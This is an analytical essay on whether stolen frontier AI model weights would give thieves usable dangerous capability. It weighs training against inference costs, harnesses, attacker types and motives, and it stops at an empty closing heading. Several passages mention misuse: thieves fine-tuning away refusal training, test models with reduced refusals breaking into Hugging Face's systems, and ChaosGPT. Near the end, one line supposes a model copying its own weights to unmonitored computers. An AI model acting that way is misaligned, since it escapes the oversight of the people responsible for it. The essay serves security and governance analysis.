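# Whether stolen frontier model weights give thieves usable dangerous capability

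## What a weights thief would have, and what would stay behind

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. It is stored as computer files that consist mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which makes those models closed. A model is open-weight if anyone may download, run and modify its weights. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

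Somebody could steal a closed model by copying its files. Developers and governments fear this because the most capable models might help a thief break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and because the thief could run the copy where the developer can't monitor or stop it. People disagree about how much the thief would gain. Some argue that the thief would get a frontier model without paying for the most expensive step in building it, and without the developer's controls. Others argue that the thief would still lack the hardware and skill to use the model well, and could wait some months and download something nearly as good.

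### What is in the file

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces more text, in units called tokens, each about the length of a short word. The architecture is the fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that the computer performs. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications, and the same architecture with random weights produces gibberish. A frontier model may have a trillion weights or more.

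A training program sets the model's weights, starting from random values and using a large amount of text. The program feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. For each weight w, the program calculates the slope of the loss and changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, so w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. One step barely improves the model, but after trillions of tokens the weights encode whatever patterns in the text help with prediction, including grammar, programming languages and a good deal of chemistry.

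Model weights take up little storage but require a great deal of computing to produce. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary shop-bought drive. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cites estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU is the kind of chip on which developers train and run models). It gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens of output. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are for older models, and a low price per token does not mean that a thief can easily assemble the machines. But the imbalance explains why RAND singled out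 the weights for protection, since only they combine the results of all the spending on chips, data and research in a form that a person can copy.

### The rest of the service

Suppose a customer asks a commercial AI service to find the fault in a program. The request goes to the developer's servers, where classifiers, usually smaller models, check it for signs of misuse. It then goes to a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness adds standing instructions and the customer's files, then passes the text to the inference software. This software spreads the weights across a group of chips and computes the output token by token, usually for many customers at once. If the output contains a command to run the faulty program, the harness runs it, feeds back the error message and starts the loop again. The developer logs what happens and can close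 the account. The classifiers, monitoring and account bans are provider-side safeguards, since they run on the developer's machines.

Someone who stole only the weights would have none of this, but some of it is easy to do without. The clearest example is the architecture. A thief cannot run the weights without knowing it, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights themselves. An engineer can memorise it, many more employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from how the weights are organised. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, was a little more cautious in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said that the architecture cannot always be fully inferred and that a thief also needs some understanding of machine learning, but he called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with the work of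 producing the weights.

Inference software and harnesses are also replaceable in principle, because programmers have written free versions of both for open-weight models. It is harder to say whether a thief using these replacements would get as much out of a stolen model as its developer does. The developer's hardware stays behind, so the thief has to own or rent other hardware.

A thief benefits from leaving the provider-side safeguards behind. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers now combine protections in training, in deployment, and in monitoring after deployment. The stolen weights contain only the protections added in training.

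That leaves the training data and the know-how held in the research code, the records of what failed, and the people who remember why. A thief can run a finished model without these, but they would help in improving it or building its successor. Nevo lists the code base, the algorithmic insights and the training data as assets that deserve their own protection.

A thief is perhaps unlikely to get the weights alone, although assuming so simplifies the analysis. If the architecture is less well guarded than the weights, an intruder who reached the weights could probably have taken the architecture and inference code too. An employee who steals the weights may already know both. It is safer to assume that a competent thief gets the weights and a fair amount of the code, but data centres and experienced staff are much harder to take.

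### Which version of the model

Developers train models in stages, so what a thief gets depends on which stage the stolen copy comes from. The first large training run produces a model that continues text. If asked a question, it may well respond with five more, as if it were continuing an exam paper. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools and refuse some requests (this last part is called refusal training). heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which summarises the latest edition of the Bengio review, says that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. A thief who took only the weights from the first run would therefore have no refusals to deal with, but would also lack a seemingly growing share of the finished model's ability. A thief who took the finished model would get that ability along with the refusals.

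A third version, one that refuses fewer requests, may suit a thief best. Developers need to test a model without its usual refusals to learn the worst it can do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026), it described those models as running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". It is unclear from that phrase whether OpenAI had trained a separate set of weights or had only switched off controls around the ordinary ones. Only a separate set of weights would give a thief a model that already refuses less. In either case, the version that customers use is not the only one on a developer's machines. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use, the public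 service, and installations that a customer runs on its own premises.

### Who might take it, and for what

RAND sorts attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The categories describe operations, and one country may run operations in several of them. Nevo gave rough sizes in his interview, and the table repeats them as stated.

| Category | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
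|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, or experienced hackers who try the same trick on everyone | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic or low-priority attacks | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups; also insiders | Dozens of people | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Everyday operations of the leading state agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hundreds of people | Up to $10 million |
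| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people | Perhaps $1 billion |

The scale measures the ability to break in and was not designed to measure the ability to use what is stolen. A thief can have one without the other. OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher and a ransomware gang, because defending against either costs about the same. The researcher may know how to run the model but lack the hardware, while the gang has money but perhaps nobody who has ever operated a large model. States that can mount an OC5 operation, the top of the scale, can generally also find chips and engineers. They are the hardest thieves to keep out, and in 2024 RAND judged that full protection against OC5 operations was not yet possible.

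Nevo says attackers at the lower levels usually want money or amusement. Someone stealing weights in particular might have any of at least four goals, each with different requirements.

A thief who wants to carry out one attack needs the model to do one job for a while, so later, better models do not matter. Nevo worries most about this case. Commercial use requires much more, because the thief has to serve many customers cheaply and keep up with rivals who are improving their own models. A company or state might instead want the weights to speed up its own AI research. It would miss the training data and know-how most, and the stolen weights would lose value as the field advanced, but Nevo thinks the theft could still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

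Anyone who can upload a file can publish the weights, as the people who leaked Meta's Llama in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024 showed. After publication, the table above no longer holds, because the amateur in the top row has the same file as the intelligence agency in the bottom row.

### A thin public record

The public record has too little evidence of what thieves have done with stolen frontier weights to settle these questions. Llama and Miqu both leaked, but neither was closely guarded, and Nevo does not regard either leak as the kind of event his study was about.

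The closest recent case is two break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs and adapts models for other businesses. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese-language account of the company's notice, lists unfinished model weights from a small number of customers among the data the intruders reached. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, also lists partially created models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". None of the three accounts suggests that these were frontier weights or that anyone has since run them.

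By 杨's account, the intruders were a criminal group looking for access tokens, the digital keys that let a customer use a model over the internet. Such groups resell the tokens, and the victim pays for the computing. Some victims have run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. A stolen token gives its user access to the developer's working hardware, software and harness. For a thief who wants money, a token may be better to steal than the weights, at least until someone notices the charges.

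Companies can also try to catch up with a frontier developer through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China rejects the accusation. Even if it is correct, nobody in these cases took the original model's weights. Distillation produces a new model, with its own weights, that may be weaker than the original, so these cases are poor evidence about what someone with the original weights could do.

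The short list of known thefts doesn't prove that there have been few. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that had taken a frontier model would have strong reason to keep it secret. Evidence about what thieves could do with stolen weights therefore has to come indirectly, from open-weight models, which anyone can run and test, from leaks, from developers' reports on their own systems, and from experiments on whether AI helps people do harmful things.

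### Five conditions

People who disagree about whether stolen weights give a thief "usable dangerous capability" often have different parts of that phrase in mind. A stolen model gives a thief such a capability only if five things are true.

1. The thief can run the model. This takes chips with enough memory between them to hold the weights, and enough speed for the output to arrive while it is still of use.
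2. The thief gets the model's full performance. A copy may run and still do worse than the developer's service, for want of good inference software, a good harness or the last stages of post-training.
3. Safeguards do not hold the thief back. With the provider-side ones gone, this depends on how well the refusals in the weights survive in the hands of someone who wants to be rid of them.
4. The model offers something that the thief could not get otherwise. An open-weight model might do the job, or a paid account with the developer, or a stolen key.
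5. The thief can turn the model's output into harm. Instructions for growing a pathogen are still only text, and somebody has to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid arrest.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available means. Uplift therefore depends on both of the last two conditions, and a very capable model can provide little of it.

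Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each condition would be a mistake if they were averages over all thieves, because the conditions are not independent. A state with its own data centres is likely to have engineers who can get good performance from a model, and laboratories or hacking units that can act on the results. A lone amateur is likely to lack all of these. Multiplying the averages would therefore understate the danger from the state and overstate the danger from the amateur. The conditions a thief must meet also depend on motive. A company that steals a model to sell its services can profit without meeting the fifth condition, and a thief who only wants to publish the weights need not be able to run them, provided that someone who downloads them can.

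## The case that theft hands over the capability

The preface to RAND's 2024 report calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company's work and says that stealing them would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time protecting one file, because an attacker who got all of it would have "the entire neural network".

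Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Training is by far the most expensive step in making a frontier model.
2. The weights contain the result of that training.
3. Running a trained model costs little in comparison.
4. The developer's controls either stay on its own servers or come off in the thief's hands.
5. The stolen model may be one that nobody outside the developer can yet use.
6. So a thief may get, for little money, a dangerous capability that outsiders lack and that nobody can supervise or withdraw.

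RAND and Nevo supply the first four premises. The best support for the fifth comes from events in 2026.

### Expensive to make, cheap to run

One of RAND's two reasons for defending the weights in particular is their value to a thief. RAND says that someone who has stolen a model needs only knowledge of its architecture and enough computing power for inference, which means running the model to produce output. RAND calls unrestricted abuse at that point "eminently feasible".

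The comparison uses the 2024 figures, in which training a model cost $78 million to nearly $200 million and running one cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (RAND also gives the running cost as about $0.0065 per word, but it must mean per thousand words, since three words make about four tokens.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief who needed ten million tokens of output would pay $50.

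In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that a thief saves even more than the training bill, which leaves out the cost of talent and infrastructure. He called the computing needed to run a model "negligible" and described the architecture and the necessary skill as minor too.

RAND's other reason for focusing on the weights is that they are easier to guard than training data. Developers scrape much of that data from public sources or buy it from dealers, so they can hardly keep it to themselves. The weights fill terabytes, which gives a company a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. That is a good reason to guard the weights, but it isn't evidence of how much a thief could do with them.

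RAND's evidence, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, is mostly about how attackers might reach the weights and how a company might stop them. The claim that abuse would be easy after a theft comes from a paragraph explaining why the study covers weights and leaves out other assets. The reasoning in that paragraph is sensible, but RAND did not test it.

The cost comparison also depends on the thief. No terrorist group could pay $200 million to train a model, but a large state easily could, so theft mainly saves a state time, chips and expertise. Running costs vary even more. At the price that puts one project at $50, a national service producing a trillion tokens a day would cost $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year. Premise 3 is therefore open to doubt for thieves who plan to use the model on a large scale or who lack access to suitable machines, and the cost of running current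 models matters more than the 2024 price.

### What happens to the controls

Some controls run on the developer's systems, so they don't come with stolen weights. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). Neither the company nor the government could have switched off a copy on a thief's machines.

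A stolen model keeps its refusal training, but Nevo says "we know you can fine-tune those away", meaning that a fairly small amount of further training would remove the refusals. Lisa Thiergart makes the same argument in *Security*, a conference talk (Thiergart, 2025). She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option, within three years, of security that could withstand a state's highest-priority operations. She considers the loss of expensive intellectual property a smaller harm than a thief being able to remove the safety training and the developer losing any say in who uses the model and for what. Clinton similarly said in 2023 that Anthropic worried more about the technology spreading than about its intellectual property.

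Neither Nevo nor Thiergart offers much evidence on this point. Thiergart only asserts it, and Nevo cites what people learned from the 2023 leak of Meta's Llama. That model is old, and developers have since had three years to make refusals harder to remove. It is uncertain whether they have succeeded and whether removing the refusals damages the rest of the model.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Hendrix that Mythos and Fable come from the same base model but that Anthropic retrained only Fable to refuse offensive hacking work. Anthropic also put a classifier in front of Fable to block malicious requests. Mythos, he said, will write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software) for anyone who asks. If he is right, someone who stole Mythos to hack would have few refusals to remove.

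### Models that only the developer has

In 2023 Nevo was not worried about the models of the day, but he told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national security importance within two years. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that also published Nevo's interview, released an episode called *China’s AI runs on American chips*. It describes Mythos, which Anthropic built in 2026, as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. If that is right, Nevo's estimate was a few months too early.

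Developers now hold back some of their best models. Stamos said in June that Anthropic had never released Mythos to the public. In September OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Mathur (2026) reports in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* that by early December Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models, but advises readers to treat the companies' claims with some skepticism.

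If a developer keeps training models but holds off releasing them, its servers contain a model that no customer can buy, and the longer it waits, the further ahead of anything on sale that model may be. Delaying release out of caution therefore makes theft more attractive unless security also improves.

But an unavailable model may not be much better than the models people can already get. Stamos organised an open letter from security leaders saying that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but not uniquely good. He thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and was especially good at writing working exploits, but that its lead was large on some tests and small on others. He was arguing for the government to lift its order, so he had a reason to play Mythos down. He also accused Anthropic of playing it up. The most doubtful part of premise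 5 is therefore how much an unreleased model adds to what a thief could get elsewhere.

### A rival state and a small group

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access the companies' weights, and for details of their defences. Alper describes the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report.

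His letters warned that a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity if it stole the weights of an advanced model, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click if it stole them.

People often make these claims together, but one could be true without the other. The table shows how each claim depends on the premises above and what else it needs.

| Premise | For a rival state to gain strategically | For a small group to gain the means of mass harm |
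|---|---|---|
| Training is the costly step | True, though time and chips matter more than money | True, since no small group could pay for it |
| The weights contain the result | Needed across many kinds of work | Needed for one dangerous kind of work |
| Running the model is cheap | Needed on the scale of an industry or a research programme | Needed for one project |
| The controls come off | Matters for hacking and weapons, and little for most research or business | Essential |
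| Outsiders have nothing as good | The model must beat the state's own best | Nothing the group can already get would do the job |
| Further premise | The advantage lasts long enough to matter | The group gets the file and can act on the model's output |

The claim about a rival state is easier to support, at least in a modest form. A state that already has data centres and engineers gains something by stealing a model better than any of its own, even if it can't run the model for everybody and even if the model's refusals are hard to remove. Both American parties share this worry. In April 2026 the Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies and, according to Senator Banks's office (2026), asked whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models.

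Khanna claims that theft would bring much more than a modest gain. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If so, stealing a model on its release day would give China that level of ability about half a year early, or somewhat earlier if the developer had been holding the model back. In August 2024, when Chinese developers were further behind, Nevo spoke of a gain of years.

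A country short of chips has the most to gain from stealing a model's weights, because they contain the results of training done on someone else's chips. But the theft would not give it the chips that American companies will use to train their next model, so the American lead could soon reappear.

How much a six-month lead is worth depends on how one expects AI research to progress. Thiergart expects AI models to do much of the work of improving AI, so that each advance speeds up the next. She argues that if sabotage interrupted a country's project at that stage, even briefly, the country might never catch up. American developers therefore have a reason to invest in security even if China has drawn level and has little left to steal. The same reasoning would apply to a head start gained by theft, since that too would compound. People who share her expectation will consider six months very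 valuable, while those who expect progress to remain gradual will think Khanna has exaggerated its value.

The claim about a small group would matter more if it were true, and it needs more support. Nevo's version applies if an evaluation shows that people could use a model to do something terrible. The dispute is over whether any model meets that condition, and in 2024 Nevo did not say that one did. He worried most about biological weapons, though he admitted that his work in biosecurity might bias him. He thought language models were on the verge of giving useful advice in biology, but that it was unclear whether they would be a "game changer".

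Official concern has grown since then. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, says that developers and the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack using AI as a credible concern. Their concern is far from proof that a stolen model would enable a small group to carry one out.

Nevo has better evidence that some people would try. Less than a month after GPT-4 came out, somebody published ChaosGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 as an autonomous agent with the goal of destroying humanity. It didn't get far and may have been a joke. It also involved no theft, so it is stronger evidence of what people are willing to attempt than of what stolen weights would let them do.

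A small group would also have to get hold of the file. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were only just reaching the level of security designed to stop crime syndicates and dishonest employees, though this informal estimate is now more than a year old. Nevo also worries about employees. Suppose a company gives 50 people full access to the weights and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that at least one leaks the file is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This treats a manager's 2% doubt about a colleague as a 2% chance of theft, which is probably too high for carefully chosen staff, and it assumes the 50 decisions are independent. Even so, a group with no hackers might obtain a model if an employee sold it or put it online.

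A stolen model gradually loses value to a state as other models improve, but a group planning one attack only needs a model that is good enough for that attack. If no freely available model is good enough, a theft could matter a great deal, even when the best free model is only a few months behind the stolen one. Once a freely available model is good enough, the group can download it instead of stealing one.

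## The case that stolen weights are worth less than they seem

Sceptics mostly accept that a frontier model is expensive to train and that its weights contain the results, but they question how much a thief gains by stealing them. The best models may have become expensive to run, a user may need other things besides the weights, and some of the usual reasons for stealing weights may be bad ones. These arguments are separate and apply to different thieves.

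### Paying at every use

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, made the argument about running costs in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the first large training run. OpenAI then announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Users can get better answers from such a model by paying for more inference, which lets it write out more reasoning.

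In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compared a model to an employee who has to write a report. Pre-training is like sending the employee through school and university, and extra inference is like allowing 100 minutes for the report instead of 10. The employer pays for the schooling once but for the extra minutes on every report.

Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as using five times (10^0.7) as much pre-training. By that rule, using 10,000 times as much inference is equivalent to using about 630 times (10^2.8) as much pre-training.

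He then imagines that pre-training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much inference. Stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million would drop below $5 million in two years. The thief would still pay for all the inference.

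Ord gives a rough formula for the total computing, C, that a model needs over its lifetime:

C ≈ ND + P + dNI

N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens in the training text, P the computing for post-training, d the number of answers users ask for, and I the number of tokens the model generates for each answer. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord suggests N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. A thief avoids the computing for training (ND and P) but still needs the computing to generate answers (dNI). Ord assumes P is small in this scenario, and with P left out, the formula gives the following savings.

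| Answers the thief wants | Share of computing saved at 1,000 tokens per answer | Share saved at 100,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | Over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 1 billion | 91% | 9% |
| 100 billion | 9% | 0.1% |

Ord's argument holds for the lower two rows. A thief who wants a billion answers saves about nine-tenths of the computing when the answers are short, but only about a tenth when they are long. But ten thousand long answers might be plenty for planning one attack, and a thief who wants only that many still saves almost all of the computing. Those answers would total a billion tokens and cost $5,000 at RAND's 2024 price. Ord points out that someone with a single question could have a model write trillions of tokens before inference used much computing compared with training.

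The percentages may also understate how useful theft is to a large user. The thief saves the same amount of computing in every cell of the table, but that amount is a smaller share of a large user's total. Ord replied in the interview that anyone with enough computing to get much out of the weights "could have just trained your own model". That is a good reply if chips are all the thief needs. But training also takes data and experienced researchers, so a state might have plenty of chips and still be unable to train a model as good as the one it stole.

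### How much of the gain comes from inference

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at length, with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. Anthropic had improved Sonnet 3.7 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it wrote, and checked how far the older model fell below that line. He attributed this gap to better training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

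On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose by 34 percentage points, 28 of which came from longer answers. Longer answers also accounted for 15 of the 24 points gained on a science test and 45 of the 49 gained on a mock mathematics competition. Inference therefore accounted for 63% to 92% of the gains.

These figures cover three tests and one early reasoning model, and Ord had to guess which model it was built on. They show that a thief needs chips as well as weights, but not that 63% to 92% of the improvement would stay behind after a theft. As Ord says, reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long, and what it learned is stored in the weights. Someone with the chips but only the older weights could not count on getting the 28 points, and neither could someone with the new weights but too few chips.

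Ord also expects the cost of running models to keep growing. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much inference. He thinks that by October 2025 they had nearly used up the reinforcement learning gains that took little compute, which would leave longer and longer answers as the main way to use more compute to improve performance.

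Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It points out that he took the 10,000-fold figure largely from an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods may have changed the relationship since. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, for example, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

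A thief would get only part of that saving. Better chips and inference software would make a stolen model cheaper to run. But some of the fall in cost comes from newer models that are smaller or reason more briefly, and the thief would still have the old one. A thief with enough skill and computing power could use distillation to train a smaller model on the stolen one's outputs, though Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle. Falling costs therefore weaken Ord's argument but do not refute it. They also make open-weight models cheaper to run, so by the time a thief can run last year's stolen model cheaply, there may be less reason to want it.

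### Inference that happens before the theft

The inference discussed so far is what Ord calls inference at deployment, which happens when somebody uses the finished model. Developers can also use inference during training. They have a model reason at great length, keep its best work, and train a new model to produce work of that quality without the long reasoning. The developer pays for this inference and the results go into the weights, so a thief would get them for free.

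In the simplest version, a model writes many proofs and computer programs, the developer checks which are correct, and the good ones become training data. A more ambitious version repeats the process over and over. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself:

1. A neural network looked at a position and suggested moves.
2. A search program used the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made it a much stronger player than the network alone.
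3. DeepMind had two copies of this stronger player play 25,000 games against each other.
4. It then trained the network to choose the moves that the search had chosen, and started again with the improved network.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the network with search had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network without search had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. A thief with the final network would have had a professional-level player that needed almost no compute to run. To get a superhuman player, the thief would also have had to write and run the search.

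Ord thought in 2025 that a similar loop might work for language models, but was far from sure. It might stop producing improvements after a few rounds, or require larger and larger models. If it worked, the case for guarding weights would be stronger than it was before reasoning models. Ord also warned that a company could greatly improve its best model this way without outsiders knowing, so the most valuable weights might be ones few people knew existed.

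Developers already use some inference during training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model has to produce answers before they can be rewarded. xAI reportedly spent about as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, although Ord thought the improvement was small for that much computing. He expects developers to use inference both in training and at deployment. How much a thief would save depends on how developers divide inference between the two, which they don't usually publish.

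### The same model in different hands

If a model does better with more inference, the same stolen weights could be more capable in the hands of a thief with more computing power. A state with large data centres could let the model reason for a long time about thousands of problems at once, while a terrorist group might struggle to pay for enough output to be useful. Ord told 80,000 Hours that an early version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle his ten-year-old child could do in a couple of minutes. If every step of planning an attack took that much inference, the cost could stop a small group even if it had the weights.

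The computing power needed to run a model would also limit a state that stole one. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many. A country with more chips and electricity would then keep an advantage over another with the same weights, because it could get more work from them.

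But the shift towards inference could also make theft easier. A developer that gets its performance from long reasoning can use a smaller model, and RAND counted the large size of the weights as an advantage for defenders. A limit on how much data can leave a data centre protects a small file less than a large one.

In February, Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that growth in inference at deployment would "lower" the importance of securing weights. In October he changed this to "somewhat lower" and moved the imagined plateau in training from GPT-4 to GPT-5. He also added a warning about thieves who need a model for only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons. They can run a great deal of inference on each task, so more models become good enough for them.

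That warning seems right, and it limits how much cost protects against a small group. A group that needs a few hundred very good answers is in the top row of the table, where the running cost is small, unless each answer takes as much text as o3's puzzle did. The warning also applies to open-weight models. If extra inference can make a weaker model good enough, the group may be able to download one instead of stealing a stronger one. However, Ord says that many current methods reach a point where more inference stops helping.

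### Weights, harness and chips

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, some people argued that an open-weight model with the same hacking ability would appear before the world had fixed its software. Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that building and using a model like Mythos takes the trained weights, a harness that suits the model, and the computing power and software to run it. Far fewer people have all three than could download the weights.

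Lambert guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion weights, and that running a model of that size would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to treat these figures as fact. If they are roughly right, one day would use up the $10,000 that RAND gives as the whole budget of a typical OC2 operation, the kind a single professional hacker might run. The $1 million budget of an OC3 operation, which could be the work of a crime syndicate, would pay for 100 days. Those budgets are for breaking in, not running a model, but they suggest that Lambert's cost would stop amateurs much more reliably than organised criminals.

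The same guesses are a reason to doubt part of Ord's scenario. Lambert guessed that other leading closed models have 3 to 5 trillion weights, compared with Ord's rough figure of 1 trillion for a GPT-4-level model. If that is correct, developers have kept making models larger as well as letting them reason for longer. A larger model costs more to train and to run, so a thief would save more on training but pay more to run it.

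Lambert was writing about openly released models and did not discuss theft. His point also applies to stolen weights because a thief and a downloader start with much the same file and need the same things to use it. But the thief gets less outside help. When a company releases a model, other people write software for it and hosting companies offer to run it, so a user may not need any chips of their own. A thief can't openly ask a hosting company to run a stolen copy of Mythos, and would have to adapt the software privately.

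In another respect, Lambert's comparison with open models is less relevant to theft. Anyone can download an open model, including many people who could never run it, which is why Lambert can say that access to the file greatly overstates access to the capability. Far fewer people can steal weights from a well-guarded company, and many of them work for states that already have chips and engineers. Lambert's argument is strongest when a thief publishes the weights, because then most people who get the file would be unable to use it.

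The harness is harder to judge. Lambert thinks Anthropic very likely built new tools for Mythos, but he says nobody outside the company knows how the system works. An intruder might take the harness along with the weights. If not, they would need a substitute, and Lambert offers no measurement of how well one would work.

### Which reasons for stealing hold up

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee lists reasons a thief might have for taking a frontier model and finds several of them weak. He calls the post hastily written, and it is better read as a set of arguments than as research.

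Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access. A country such as Russia lacks OpenAI's chips and economies of scale, so its service would cost more to run. Russia might attract customers if the stolen model were one that OpenAI had not yet released, but Banerjee assumes that OpenAI would then release its best model and win them back. That assumption looks weaker after 2026, when developers held models back over safety concerns and might have hesitated to release one just to beat a thief. The argument about price also applies only where the two services compete. A state can keep foreign services out of its own market, and a criminal may pay extra for access from a seller who won't close the account.

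Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little about how to build models, since the weights reveal little beyond the architecture. A thief might learn more if the company had trained the model on its own internal documents. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably already stolen many of the company's research secrets. His view is compatible with Nevo's view that a theft could put a company or state years ahead in AI research, because a model can help with research without revealing how its developer made it.

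Banerjee is also unsure that a thief could sell the weights to another state. A buyer might pay $100 million or more, but the weights are worth much less if an open-weight model is only a couple of months behind. The buyer would also have the same problems as the thief in selling access and learning secrets. He does not try to settle whether open models are that close, which would require measurement.

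He considers two other reasons sound. One is misuse, since a thief could remove the safety training and use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. The other is early access to an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research. He imagines a model that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast, and suggests that a thief could use it to speed up a rival programme by the same factor.

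Ord's argument about high running costs applies much more to a research programme than to a single attack. Someone planning one attack may need little inference, so the running costs would do little to stop them. A research programme needs the model to work on many problems for months, and it also needs chips to run the experiments the model proposes. A country with a fifth of OpenAI's computing power might therefore get much less than Banerjee's fivefold increase from the same weights.

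Banerjee's list also includes activists who might publish a model because they believe AI should be open. He thinks a state is unlikely to publish a stolen model, since the developer could recognise it and the theft would damage relations with the United States. He also counts the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy its weights to computers where nobody is monitoring it.

### What the sceptics concede

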